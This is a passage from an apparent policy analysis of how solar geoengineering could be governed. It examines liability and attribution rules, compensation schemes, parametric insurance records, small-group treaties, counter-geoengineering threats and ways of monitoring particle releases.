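*Ethical and Technical Challenges in Compensating for Harm* (Svoboda and Irvine, 2014) gives the example of the 2003 European heatwave. An earlier study had found that greenhouse gas emissions made a summer that hot twice as likely, so the fraction of the risk attributable to emissions was one half.

Some courts already accept probabilistic evidence of causation. According to Horton and colleagues, English judges have held that a factor caused a harm if it more than doubled the risk, while Japanese courts have awarded compensation in proportion to the probability that the defendant was responsible.

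These two rules would have very different effects on a deployer. Suppose SAI raises the yearly chance of a drought that costs a region $10 billion from 4 to 7 per cent. The fraction is about 0.43. Under the doubling rule, the region would get nothing, however many droughts it had. Under the proportional rule, it would get about $4.3 billion for each drought, which averages $0.3 billion a year. That is exactly the expected extra harm, because

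P₁ × (1 − P₀/P₁) × damage = (P₁ − P₀) × damage.

The proportional rule therefore makes the deployer pay for the extra risk it creates. The doubling rule would let the deployer raise the chance of drought to almost 8 per cent without paying. Above 8 per cent, it would have to pay for every drought, including those that would have happened anyway.

Both calculations depend on what "without SAI" means. Svoboda and Irvine contrast a historical baseline, the conditions just before deployment, with a counterfactual baseline, the conditions that would have developed without deployment. The counterfactual baseline depends on how much greenhouse gas the world would have emitted. The figures below are invented, and all assume a 7 per cent yearly chance of drought with SAI.

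| Baseline | Yearly chance of drought | Fraction attributable to SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Just before deployment | 3% | 0.57 |
| No SAI, deep emission cuts | 4% | 0.43 |
| No SAI, high emissions | 9% | None, since SAI lowered the risk |

The region would win under the doubling rule only with the historical baseline. Scientists can observe that baseline, but using it would also hold the deployer liable for warming since deployment that SAI did not cause. With high emissions as the baseline, the region would have no claim even if it were much drier than before. This could be common, because the models that Horton and colleagues review suggest that monsoon disruption would be worse in a warmer world without SAI. Victims and deployers would each argue for the baseline that suited them, and later observations could not settle the dispute.

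A government that disliked a ruling could easily find experts to question the models. Horton and colleagues also point out that a large, sudden deployment would stand out from natural variability more clearly than a gradual one. Liability would therefore have least effect on a programme that starts small and grows, the kind whose cost Smith and Wagner estimated. Other harms may be impossible to prove in individual cases. If the particles thinned the ozone layer, skin cancer might become slightly more common, but no patient could show that SAI caused their case.

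### Reynolds's fund for field research

Large outdoor experiments could also harm other countries. Reynolds (2015), in *An economic analysis of liability and compensation for harm*, proposes an international agreement that would combine common rules for research with a compensation fund and limited liability for states. A state could defend itself by showing that it had met its duty of care by taking reasonable precautions. The common rules would help a tribunal decide what counted as reasonable. The fund could compensate people who were harmed despite those precautions.

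Reynolds argues that the incentives for SAI research differ from those for ordinary dangerous activities. A shipowner keeps the profit from a voyage, but other countries can use what an SAI experiment reveals, including evidence that SAI is too dangerous. A state that had to pay for every harm but earned nothing from this knowledge would do too little research, for the same reason that the free driver in the example chooses 0. The duty-of-care defence reduces this problem.

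The scheme would do less to restrain a free driver, which could call the early stages of deployment an experiment. Players in ARIA's simulations exploited the same unclear boundary between experiments and deployment. A small experiment would also affect the weather only weakly, so harm would be harder to prove than for full deployment. Reynolds returned to the idea in *International Compensation and Liability*, a chapter of his 2019 book on solar geoengineering. He again suggested a fund for large outdoor research but offered only initial thoughts on deployment. He also acknowledged that states strongly resist paying compensation.

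### Who owes what to whom

Svoboda and Irvine doubt that anyone could design a just compensation scheme, even if scientists could attribute harms to stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). They consider three principles for deciding who should pay and find a case in which each seems unfair. If the deployers pay, a poor island state that joined a coalition to save itself from rising seas would owe money it does not have. If those who benefit pay, a state that opposed SAI would have to pay because its own climate happened to improve. If those who can afford it pay, a rich state that refused to take part and argued against deployment would have to pay for harm caused by the states that went ahead.

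They find it equally hard to say who is owed compensation. A northern port might lose the ice-free winters that warming would have brought. Fishing communities would still suffer from ocean acidification, which SAI does not cause. Future generations raise a further problem. SAI could change the circumstances in which people meet and have children, so many people born decades later would not have existed without it. It is hard to claim that SAI made them worse off, even if they live in poverty.

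Money cannot compensate people who die, or a community that has to leave the place its culture depends on. A promise to pay also doesn't make the harm permissible. Svoboda and Irvine give the example of a developer who demolishes a house without the owner's consent and then offers generous compensation.

In *Response to Svoboda and Irvine*, Reynolds (2014) objects that none of these problems is unique to solar geoengineering. Almost every public policy leaves some people worse off, and governments tax people who oppose what the money pays for. Cutting emissions would also burden poor countries that did little to cause climate change. He adds that Svoboda and Irvine exaggerate the likely harm, and cites a model in which SAI could offset 93 per cent of temperature changes and 56 per cent of rainfall changes without leaving any region worse off.

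The comparison with public policy is a good answer to anyone who would reject SAI simply because it creates losers. But governments can compensate losers at home through courts and tax offices, and no similar institutions exist between states. The rainfall figure also looks optimistic. Pfrommer found, using the average of his thirteen models, that any amount of SAI would leave at least one region's rainfall further from its preindustrial level than warming alone would.

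*Towards a Just Solar Radiation Management Compensation System* (Garcia, 2014) defends the polluter-pays principle. This principle has a clear advantage for restraining a free driver, because a deployer that can leave compensation to the rich or those who happen to benefit has no financial reason to hold back. *Compensation for Geoengineering Harms and No-Fault Climate Change Compensation* (Wong, Douglas and Savulescu, 2014) favours compensating victims of climate harm without first establishing fault. This would be better for victims, but it would restrain the deployer only if the deployer's contributions rose with the amount of cooling.

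Willners (2026), in *The Liability of Greenhouse Gas Emitters for Harm Due to Solar Geoengineering*, argues that emitters who did not deploy SAI can still be liable for the harm it causes, because they helped create the circumstances that made deployment an understandable response. He calls this the Emitter Pays Principle and finds it especially attractive when deployment is a pardonable act of self-defence. For example, if a country facing lethal heat cooled the planet and damaged a neighbour's harvest, the states whose emissions caused the heat could owe the neighbour compensation. Willners does not present his principle as a replacement for the deployer's liability, so the deployer could owe compensation too.

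The comparison with self-defence is open to dispute. The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith, in *Who May Geoengineer*, thinks there is a strong case that dangerous geoengineering redirects a threat onto other people, which is harder to justify than resisting an attacker. The neighbour in the example did not cause the heat. But this objection is mainly about what the deployer may do, and the emitters could still owe compensation for putting the deployer in that position.

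Emitter liability would reduce the deployer's share of the bill and so have the same effect as a fund. In the five-bloc example, reducing that share from the whole bill to a fifth would improve the outcome, but reducing it to nothing would make the outcome much worse. Emitter liability would probably do little to reduce what the most likely free drivers pay, however, because the United States, China and India are themselves among the largest emitters.

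### Whether a powerful deployer would accept a court

Existing law gives victims only a weak basis for claiming compensation. *International Compensation and Liability* finds a possible basis in customary law for claims against a state whose SAI programme broke international law, but a victim would first have to show the breach. Reichwein and colleagues (2015) stressed the limits of these customary rules for problems that involve great uncertainty and a choice between risks. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states that breach their obligations may owe compensation for climate harm, but only if there is a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm. A claim over SAI would face the same difficulty in proving causation.

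The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Of the ten states that could build a fleet for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), Britain, Germany, Japan, Canada and India have accepted its jurisdiction in general, with exceptions. The United States, China, Russia, France and Brazil have not. A state may also refuse to comply with a ruling. In 1986 the court held that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation for mining its harbours and supporting armed rebels. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991 without receiving the compensation.

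States have been just as wary in climate talks. When they adopted the Paris Agreement, they agreed that its article on loss and damage "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". C2G2's *Solar Geoengineering, Compensation, and Parametric Insurance* cites this passage as a sign of how unwelcome the subject is. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) still lists who should pay for damage as an open question for lawmakers.

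The free driver in the five-bloc example has good reason to refuse liability, because it loses nothing if it acts alone but loses 2 under strict liability and 1.75 under a scheme that also credits benefits. If other states can stop it from deploying without their consent, it loses 2 without an agreement, so a scheme that credits benefits would leave it 0.25 better off. Horton and Keith (2019) consider a similar bargain, in which states that want to deploy offer compensation to reduce other states' opposition. They suggest providing it through insurance that pays without proof of cause.

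Liability is therefore more plausible as a condition for other states' consent than as a restraint on a state that can deploy without it. Opponents would still have to believe that the deployer would pay, perhaps decades later and under another government. They could ask it to deposit the money with a neutral body before the first flight. That would solve much of the enforcement problem, but the two sides would still have to agree on who decides which droughts the deposit should cover.

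## Insurance that pays on weather readings instead of proof of cause

Parametric insurance pays a fixed sum when a measured quantity, such as rainfall, crosses a set value, whatever the cause, so a victim need not prove that SAI was to blame. The two sides could agree before the first flight which droughts would bring a payment. In 2019, Horton and Keith proposed in *Multilateral parametric climate risk insurance* that states wanting to deploy SAI guarantee cheap parametric insurance to any state that asks for it. In return, the insured states would promise not to obstruct the deployment.

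### How a policy would work

Suppose a country's monsoon normally brings 800 millimetres of rain. The country and the insurance fund choose an index, such as the average rainfall from June to September at fifty named weather stations, and set a trigger of 600 millimetres. In any year when the index ends the season below the trigger, the fund pays the country $1 billion without anyone assessing the damage.

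Suppose further warming without SAI would bring such a drought in one year out of ten. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be 10 per cent of $1 billion, or $100 million a year. In the deployers' climate models, SAI lowers the chance of drought to 6 per cent, so the deployers guarantee the country a premium of $60 million. The country pays this into a central fund that the members govern together, and the deployers cover whatever else the fund needs. Horton and Keith suggest a policy might last at least a decade.

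If the true yearly chance of drought under SAI is p, the guarantee costs the deployers an average of

$1 billion × p − $60 million

a year. That is nothing if p is 6 per cent, as they expect, and $90 million if p is 15 per cent, as the country fears.

### Whether the offer would prove confidence

Deployers who trust their models expect the guarantee to be "effectively costless", as C2G2 puts it, whereas deployers who privately put the chance of drought at 15 per cent would expect to lose $90 million a year. Horton and Keith therefore think that offering the guarantee would demonstrate confidence and push deployers to do more research before committing themselves.

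But an expected loss of $90 million would not deter an insincere deployer that had much more to gain. If cooling were worth $10 billion a year to it, it would offer the insurance whatever it believed about the monsoon. For the expected loss to outweigh that gain, the payout would have to exceed about $111 billion per drought, or the deployer would have to insure more than a hundred countries against the same error.

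The guarantee also costs honest deployers money if they are unsure. Suppose they think 2 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely, for an average of 6 per cent. At 10 per cent, they pay $40 million a year. At 2 per cent, they gain nothing, because they would lose the country as a customer when it could buy the same cover elsewhere for $20 million. Their average cost is therefore $20 million a year.

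The offer is better at discouraging exaggeration. A deployer that claimed SAI would cut the chance of drought to 3 per cent would have to sell the policy for $30 million, and would lose money if the claim was false.

### Whether consent would pay

Horton and Keith also argue that a country that opposes deployment may gain more from accepting the insurance than from blocking SAI, whether or not SAI works. The country has fewer droughts and a lower premium if SAI works, and receives payouts if it fails. The argument depends on how much of the loss the policy covers. If each drought costs the country $5 billion and the insurance pays $1 billion, the country still loses $4 billion per drought.

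| | Yearly chance of drought | Premium | Average uninsured loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAI, ordinary insurance | 10% | $100m | $400m | $500m |
| SAI works as the deployers expect | 6% | $60m | $240m | $300m |
| SAI turns out as the country fears | 15% | $60m | $600m | $660m |

If the country's fears are right, it loses $160 million a year by consenting. With cover of C billion dollars, its yearly cost in that case would be

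0.15 × (5 − C) + 0.06 × C = 0.75 − 0.09C

billion dollars, compared with 0.5 billion without SAI. The insurance therefore makes consent safe only if it covers at least $2.8 billion of the $5 billion loss. Horton, Lefale and Keith (2020), in *Parametric Insurance for Solar Geoengineering*, concede in a note that states would be worse off even with reduced-rate insurance if SAI went much worse than expected.

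The scheme also rewards dishonesty, because a country that wanted SAI could get the discount by pretending to oppose it. Horton and Keith suggest that countries might give up some say over deployment in proportion to the cheap cover they buy, but they admit this could be unfair. A poor country that needed the insurance most would have the least influence over the programme.

### The record of the regional schemes

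Groups of governments already buy parametric insurance together in the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific. The Caribbean scheme, CCRIF, began in 2007 and also covers Central America. Under most of its policies, CCRIF feeds measurements of a storm or earthquake into a computer model of the damage and pays if the modelled loss exceeds an agreed amount, rather than paying directly on a weather reading. It had paid out $483 million by July 2026, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026).

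Payment is usually fast. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, CCRIF paid the government $91.9 million within 14 days, its largest combined payout (CCRIF, 2026). All its members renewed their policies that year, and the scheme has since raised its total cover to $1.8 billion (Willard, 2026, *CCRIF lifts parametric risk pool coverage another 14.5% to $1.8bn*).

African Risk Capacity, which the African Union set up in 2012, has paid more than $230 million to 14 countries, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Approves $6 Million Grant to Strengthen Disaster Risk Management*. Its best-known failure was in Malawi. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes how the government paid $4.7 million for drought insurance for the 2015/16 season. The policy would pay if the insurer's model estimated that more than 1.39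 million people were affected. After a severe drought, the government and aid agencies found that 6.5 million people needed food, but the model's estimate was 20,594, so the policy paid nothing.

African Risk Capacity (2016) compared its satellite rainfall data with Malawi's rain gauges and found that they agreed. The error came from the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen. Many had switched to a 90-day variety, and the rain had failed at the wrong time for it. With the crop corrected, the model showed about 2 million people affected, and the insurer agreed to pay $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after Malawi had declared an emergency, and covered about 2 per cent of the estimated $395 million cost of the response. The insurer rejected ActionAid's criticisms and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts on the model,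 according to VOA. Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season, though it later bought insurance again.

Insurers call this mismatch between the index and the loss basis risk. An earlier scheme in Malawi used a national drought average and never paid, because whenever one part of the country was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average from triggering a payout. SAI could make such mismatches more common. It might change when and where rain falls, and farmers would change their crops in response, so a model that fitted past harvests could fail. Malawi was also fortunate that its insurer, which belongs to a development organisation, agreed to amend the policy after the drought, whereas a deployer that stood to pay billions might insist on the original terms.

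The Pacific scheme began as a pilot in 2013. In 2014, Tonga received $1.3 million, more than half of its government's contingency budget, within ten days of a cyclone. But the Solomon Islands received nothing after floods that year, because its policy covered only cyclones and forecasters had classed the storm as a tropical depression. Its government left the scheme. Vanuatu received $1.9 million after Cyclone Pam caused losses of about $450 million in 2015, and left three years later after another storm that its policy did not cover. By 2020, only six of the fifteen eligible countries had ever enrolled.

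The scheme has since recovered. The Solomon Islands are insured again, and total cover for the 2026–27 season is $68 million, up from $52 million a season earlier, according to InsuranceAsia News. When a cyclone in April 2026 fell just short of the threshold for a payout to Fiji, the insurer made a voluntary payment of about $545,000, according to Artemis' *PCRIC issues parametric payouts to Fiji and Solomon Islands following recent cyclones*.

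These schemes show that governments will buy parametric insurance and that it can pay within days. But they cover a much smaller share of losses than would make consent to SAI safe. Vanuatu's payout after Pam was 0.4 per cent of its loss, whereas the country in the example needed 56 per cent. The existing schemes are designed only to give governments cash for the first weeks of an emergency, so a scheme for SAI would need to be far larger.

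### Who pays the premiums

The Pacific study by Horton and colleagues found a more basic problem with the 2019 proposal, which is that a discount on premiums is worth little to a country that pays only a small share of them. Japan paid the whole premium in the pilot's first season, and outside funders went on paying at least 86 per cent for every member except the relatively rich Cook Islands. Outside funders are still needed. In November 2026 the Asian Development Bank and Japan were backing a $6 million drought insurance pilot for Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Nauru (Willard 2026, *ADB and Japan back $6m Pacific parametric drought insurance pilot*).

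Horton and colleagues concluded from the public positions of Pacific governments that these governments would accept insurance as compensation for climate harm if rich countries paid for it and it came on top of existing disaster insurance. The main bargain would then be among the rich countries. Those in favour of SAI would expect it to reduce the premium subsidies that donors pay. They would offer to cover any future subsidies above that reduced level, so that sceptical donors saved money whether or not SAI worked. The deployers would also use their own savings to fund extra transfers to the Pacific countries.

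At present the savings would be far too small to change a sceptical government's mind. Premiums for the Caribbean scheme came to about $62 million in 2024/25, including earthquake cover that SAI would not affect. Jain (2026), in *ARC Ltd. posts largest profit since inception in 2025 at $13.5m*, puts the African scheme's premiums at $48.6 million. Even if donors paid all of these premiums and SAI halved them, donors would save about $55 million a year in total. The savings would be larger under the broader flood and drought cover that Horton and colleagues envisage, but they found no estimate of its cost.

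Horton and colleagues think the rich countries' consent would matter more in any case, because those countries could retaliate against a deployer and small islands could not. This may be realistic, but it gives the least say in the bargain to the countries most exposed to the weather.

### Whether insurance would restrain a free driver

Horton and Keith designed the scheme to make agreement easier. They assume the threat of retaliation would stop any state from deploying against strong opposition. A free driver that did not fear retaliation would have no reason to insure anyone.

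If retaliation does hold the free driver back, insurance could lead to more cooling by buying off the states that would have retaliated. In the five-bloc example, the total loss is 3.75 with no cooling. It would fall to 3.5 if the other blocs accepted only one unit, but rise to 18.75 if insurance led them to accept the free driver's level of 8. The payouts would only move some of that loss from one bloc to another. The promise not to obstruct deployment should therefore apply only up to a stated level.

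Payments could also restrain the deployer, but only if they rose with the amount of cooling. The free driver in the example gains 0.25 from each unit up to 8, or 2 in all. If it had to pay a fixed premium of 1 to deploy, it would still choose 8 units. If it had to pay 0.1 for the first unit and 0.3 for each further unit, it would stop at 1 unit, which is the optimum.

Under Horton and Keith's guarantee, more cooling raises the deployer's costs in this way only if it makes the insured event more likely. Suppose the chance of drought in the monsoon country is 6 per cent with half a degree of cooling, 9 per cent with one degree and 15 per cent with one and a half. The guarantee then costs the deployer nothing at half a degree, $30 million a year at one degree and $90 million a year at one and a half. Each increase in cooling raises the deployer's costs by exactly the expected increase in payouts,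 as under proportional liability. Cyclone insurance could have the opposite effect. Several models suggest that SAI would weaken cyclones, so a deployer that insured other countries against them might save money by cooling more.

A treaty could instead set the deployer's premium in advance for each amount of sulfur injected, and satellites could check the amount. Estimating the risk from observed droughts would take too long. A country with a 10 per cent yearly chance of drought has a 26 per cent chance of two or more droughts in a decade. At a 15 per cent yearly chance, that rises to 46 per cent. Two droughts in ten years would therefore be weak evidence that SAI had made droughts more likely.

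Rising premiums restrain a deployer only if it cannot stop paying. It would be most tempted to stop after several droughts, when the fund was shortest of money. A deposit of $4 billion would help, since it would cover payouts for four droughts in the monsoon country. Even at a yearly drought risk of 15 per cent, the chance of more than four in a decade is about 1 per cent.

But an SAI programme might last a hundred years, while a policy might last only ten. When the policy expired, the deployer could refuse to renew the guarantee. The country could hardly respond by demanding an immediate end to the flights, because termination shock might hurt it more than losing its insurance. The deployer would need to commit at the start to keep the deposit full for as long as the programme ran, or to reduce the cooling gradually if it stopped doing so.

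### Harms and objections that insurance leaves out

Parametric insurance suits sudden events better than slow changes. If the monsoon weakened from 800 to 650 millimetres, farmers could lose part of every harvest without rainfall ever dropping low enough to trigger a payment. A rainfall policy also would not help a fishing country that feared SAI would lead others to cut emissions less and so make the ocean more acidic. Horton and Keith accept that their scheme does not address this fear, and that money cannot make up for some losses.

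Horton and colleagues also accept that insurance would not win over a state that objected on principle to interfering with nature, but they expect most governments to act in their own interests. Participants at a 2013 workshop in Fiji were open to solar geoengineering but worried about how little anyone knew about it, about being left out of decisions, and about research sliding into deployment. Horton and colleagues concede that insurance could not cover these concerns, though they think governments would care more about floods and droughts when deciding.

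In interviews in the Solomon Islands, people wanted to know who would be responsible if things went wrong. Insurance that pays regardless of cause does not establish who is responsible. A government could receive every payment it was due without the deployer ever admitting that SAI had caused the damage.

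## Agreements among a few states, to deploy jointly or not at all

Payments, liability and insurance would be easier to arrange if fewer governments had to agree. Horton and colleagues counted only ten states with the aerospace industry to build a large SAI fleet quickly. A treaty that bound those ten could restrain every likely free driver without waiting for the other 180 or so members of the United Nations. Ten governments also have fewer conflicting wishes to reconcile, and each would find it harder to go unnoticed if it failed to pay its share or help punish a cheat. A small-group agreement, which the literature calls minilateral, could commit its members to jointly produce an agreed level of cooling, or to produce none.

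### Thirty seats and a veto

Lloyd and Oppenheimer (2014), in *On the Design of an International Governance Framework for Geoengineering*, proposed a body that would start with at most thirty members. It would admit states that expect serious harm from climate change and could deploy SAI on their own. They think these states' wishes differ less than those of all United Nations members, and that a smaller body leaves out governments that make extreme proposals. The members would start with a temporary moratorium on deployment and a joint research programme. A scientific committee would assess experiments before and after they took place.

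By default, each member would have one vote and a veto, although Lloyd and Oppenheimer accept that powerful states may get more. The legal duties would be weak at first, because governments rarely accept strict ones while the science is uncertain. Later, the members could tighten the rules, admit more states and perhaps allow deployment after a vote with a high threshold, such as a supermajority.

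The effect of the vetoes would depend on what happens when members disagree. If the moratorium lasts until everybody agrees to lift it, one cautious member can block all cooling indefinitely. If it expires on a set date unless everybody agrees to renew it, the free driver can end it by refusing to renew. Each side would hold out for the version that suits it, so this rule could be as hard to negotiate as the level of cooling.

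Lloyd and Oppenheimer think states would join mainly to stop others from deploying first, but also to have a say in later decisions and share the research. They point to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which states gave up military uses of space partly because nobody knew who would be able to exploit them. They take that treaty and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as evidence that talks should begin before governments have invested heavily. But a moratorium on SAI would require more of states than either treaty did, because a free driver would give up relief from dangerous heat, while no government in 1959 needed Antarctica to protect its people.

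### Who gets a seat

Many countries that depend on the monsoon or are losing land to the sea could not build a fleet, so a body made up only of capable states would leave out many of the people SAI would affect most. Lloyd and Oppenheimer would give these countries seats through regional groups, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Alliance of Small Island States. The seats might rotate, like those of the elected members of the UN Security Council. This is a compromise, because they expect a larger membership to make the body more legitimate but less effective.

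The choice of members can matter more than the voting rule. Suppose cooling starts at 0 and some of the five blocs form a body in which each member can veto any increase. Cooling then rises to the lowest of the members' ideal levels.

| Blocs in the agreement, by ideal level | Level of cooling | Total loss of all five blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 7.75 |
| 2, 4 and 8 | 2 | 4.25 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 1 | 3.5 |
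| All five | 0 | 3.75 |

A pact between the two most eager blocs would produce too much cooling and more than twice the loss of the optimum, though still much less than the free-driver outcome's loss of 18.75. Leaving states out can also lead to too little cooling, if the excluded states are hot countries that want a lot of it but cannot deploy. Members would have little reason to correct either error, since models of deploying coalitions suggest that members gain by excluding states with different wishes.

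The free driver would not accept any of these arrangements willingly, because even in the pact of two its loss rises from 0 to 1. The other members need something to offer it or threaten it with.

### Threatening to warm the planet

States that object to the cooling could threaten to undo it with counter-geoengineering. They might spray a base into the stratosphere to neutralize the sulfuric acid, or release a strong warming gas such as difluoromethane. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, worked out when such a threat would lead to cooperation.

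In their main model, two states each choose how much to cool the planet or, if they have the technology, to warm it. Each state's loss is

(b/2) × (its ideal cooling − actual cooling)² + (c/2) × (its own intervention)²,

where b measures the harm from the wrong temperature and c the cost of intervening. Before acting, the states can sign one of two treaties. A deployment treaty sets the cooling that makes their combined loss smallest and divides the work equally. A moratorium forbids both cooling and warming. A treaty takes effect only if both states prefer it to acting alone, and neither can pay the other to sign.

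Suppose the eager state wants 4.5°C of cooling and the reluctant one wants 0.5°C of warming, with b = 2 and c = 1.

| | Eager state's action | Reluctant state's action | Net cooling | Eager state's loss | Reluctant state's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-driver outcome | cools 3.0 | none | 3.0 | 6.75 | 12.25 | 19.0 |
| Escalation | cools 5.8 | warms 4.2 | 1.6 | 25.2 | 13.2 | 38.5 |
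| Moratorium | none | none | 0 | 20.25 | 0.25 | 20.5 |
| Joint deployment | cools 0.9 | cools 0.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 13.4 |

If only cooling is possible, the eager state loses 6.75 by acting alone, less than it would lose under either treaty, so it signs neither. If the reluctant state can also warm the planet, it will, because the first small amount costs almost nothing and brings the temperature closer to its ideal. The eager state responds with more cooling and the reluctant state with more warming, until further steps cost more than they achieve. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash. Both states end up worse off than under free driving, and the eager state would now sign either treaty to avoid it.

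The eager state prefers the joint-deployment treaty, while the reluctant one prefers the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium prevails in such cases, because doing nothing is the more natural point to settle on. In the example, the threat then restrains the free driver but slightly raises the pair's total loss, from 19 to 20.5. Heyen and colleagues acknowledge that they would judge counter-geoengineering much more favourably if states chose joint deployment whenever both treaties were possible.

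The outcome depends on how far apart the two ideals are. Heyen and colleagues estimated b from research on temperature and economic growth, and c from the cost of injecting sulfur. They assumed the two ideals average 2.1°C of cooling. Their formulas then give roughly the following results.

| Gap between the two ideals | If states can only cool | If states can also warm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8°C | Both cool | Both cool |
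| 0.8 to 2°C | Free-driver outcome | Escalation |
| 2 to 3.6°C | Joint deployment | Joint deployment |
| 3.6 to 4°C | Joint deployment | Moratorium |
| Above 4°C | Free-driver outcome | Moratorium |

The states escalate when their disagreement is moderate. The reluctant state then prefers the contest to a deployment treaty, because it needs to do only a little warming to get a temperature close to its ideal. When the disagreement is wider, the contest is so wasteful that both would rather cooperate. But the moratorium is better for the pair than free driving only if the disagreement exceeds about 5.8°C. On these estimates, being able to warm the planet would usually make no difference or do harm.

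The estimates make SAI look expensive relative to the damage it prevents. A state that is one degree from its ideal loses only about $9 billion, so sharing the programme's cost is enough to bring the free driver into a deployment treaty when the gap is between 2 and 4°C. If the harm were a hundred times greater relative to the cost, which is closer to what worries people about free driving, cost-sharing would hardly matter, because the free driver would act alone whenever the gap exceeded about 0.3°C. The threat of warming would then be far more useful, producing joint deployment for gaps up to about 2.1°C and a moratorium beyond that.

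The prospects for an agreement also depend on how much damage warming does relative to cooling. Joint deployment has the best prospects when warming does about five times as much damage as cooling, and a moratorium when it does about a fifth as much. If warming is extremely damaging, the free driver can ignore the threat.

Heyen and colleagues also modeled seven countries, one of which, the free driver, wanted far more cooling than the other six. It disliked a treaty with all of them, because the six would outweigh it when the group set the level of cooling. But once the others could warm the planet, it would join a treaty with some of them over a much wider range of disagreement. This supports starting with a small group, although some of the states opposed to the cooling would then be outside the treaty.

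In the model, the two states choose at the same time, which hides a weakness in the threat. A reluctant state that foresaw the whole escalation would do better not to counteract the cooling, losing 12.25 instead of 13.2. A free driver that understood this might deploy first and expect no response. The reluctant state would have to convince the free driver that it would respond, perhaps by preparing the warming gas in advance, which would alarm every other government.

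### Whether members would keep their word

A treaty signed under threat must also last for decades. In *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, Lehmann (2023) studied a similar contest that two blocs repeat indefinitely. Each bloc's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal temperature, plus z times the sum of the squares of both blocs' interventions, where z is how risky governments believe geoengineering to be. Each bloc therefore worries about the other's interventions as well as its own. If either bloc breaks the agreement, both return permanently to acting alone.

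In Lehmann's example, a hot bloc wants 2 degrees of cooling, a cold bloc wants 1 degree of warming, and z is 1. Acting alone, the hot bloc cools by 5/3 of a degree and the cold one warms by 4/3, for a net cooling of only 1/3. They could get the same result by agreeing to cool by 1/6 of a degree each. The hot bloc's loss would fall from 7.33 to 2.83 per period. By cheating, it could reduce its loss to 1.71 for one period, but it would then lose 7.33 in every later one. It therefore complies if

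δ ≥ (2.83 − 1.71) / (7.33 − 1.71) = 0.2,

where δ again measures the bloc's patience. The cold bloc's threshold is also 0.2.

Lehmann searched numerically for the agreements that are hardest to break. They always set the temperature that the blocs would have reached by working against each other, and only save them the effort of doing so. He also found that the δ these agreements need does not depend on how far apart the blocs' ideal temperatures are, because a wider gap increases the temptation to cheat and the waste from the contest in the same proportion.

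His other main result is that agreements become less stable as governments come to see geoengineering as riskier. Cautious blocs would intervene less if the agreement collapsed, so its collapse is a weaker punishment. Lehmann suggests that agreements might therefore be hard to sustain in the early years, when governments are most afraid of the technology. But this effect is small in his own model. The required δ works out at

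z / (3z + 2),

which never reaches one third, however large z is. Almost any government is patient enough to meet that condition if a period is a year.

Even slow detection would not matter much. If the others took n years to notice a breach, the condition in the example would become δⁿ ≥ 0.2, so a government with a δ of 0.95 would still comply if detection took 31 years. But Lehmann warns that breaches nobody ever notices would change the incentives completely.

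The agreement is stable only because the cold bloc can retaliate. If the cold bloc could neither warm the planet nor impose sanctions with a similar effect, the hot bloc would leave at once and cool the planet by 1 degree alone, because it would then lose 2 per period instead of the 2.83 it loses under the agreement. Monitoring the free driver is therefore of little use unless somebody is willing to respond.

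### Measuring the particle layer

If members are willing to respond, they need evidence they all accept. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) proposes two technical tools for this. Three of its four authors, Roby Yahav, Amyad Spector and Doron Kushnir, work for Stardust, which is developing engineered particles for SAI. The fourth, the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, consults for the company. They say deployment would be premature, but a treaty built on their proposal would require the kind of particles Stardust hopes to make.

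The first tool is a limit on radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. Members would agree on how many watts per square metre the particles may reflect. Scientists would calculate the forcing from measurements of the particles' amount, height and size. Satellites that observe sunlight passing through the edge of the atmosphere can measure the particle layer to within about 5 per cent, at a cost of $150 million to $300 million. Measuring the reflected energy directly would cost $1 billion to $3 billion and could miss a programme of up to about 0.7 watts per square metre, even though one that large would take 5 million tonnes of particles a year.

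The other tool would identify who released the particles. Winds mix them around the globe within weeks or months, so measuring the whole layer cannot show which member exceeded its share. Manufacturers would add harmless trace elements or isotopes to each batch as markers. Twenty markers, each at one of ten levels, give 10²⁰ combinations, far more than the number of batches. A second, secret signature would identify the factory, so copying another state's label would not be enough to hide a violation. Aircraft or balloons would collect samples, and any member could check the results in a public database.

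If a state were accused of causing a drought under such a treaty, the only question would be whether it had exceeded its limit. This avoids the dispute over causation that makes liability difficult. But a country whose monsoon failed while every member complied would have no claim, so it might still want parametric insurance.

The method does not cover sulfate, the material used in most of the cost estimates and the source of all the evidence from volcanoes. Sulfur dioxide turns into particles only after its release, so nobody can build a label into them. Their size depends on conditions in the stratosphere, which makes the forcing harder to predict and control. A free driver outside the agreement could choose sulfate for these reasons. Yahav and colleagues reply that unlabelled material would reveal an unauthorized programme, though they accept that it would not show who was responsible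 for a small covert release. A large programme would be easier to trace, since satellites can already detect concentrated sulfur plumes.

Yahav and colleagues draw a cautious lesson from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, where good monitoring did not persuade several key states to accept the ban. The treaty's network of more than 300 stations identified all six North Korean nuclear tests, but the treaty has never entered into force because those states have not ratified it.

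### What happened when people tried to negotiate

The ARIA-funded crisis simulations are a further reason for caution. None of the three small groups, which had 35 players in total, agreed on a framework. Rivalry and sovereignty were among the obstacles.

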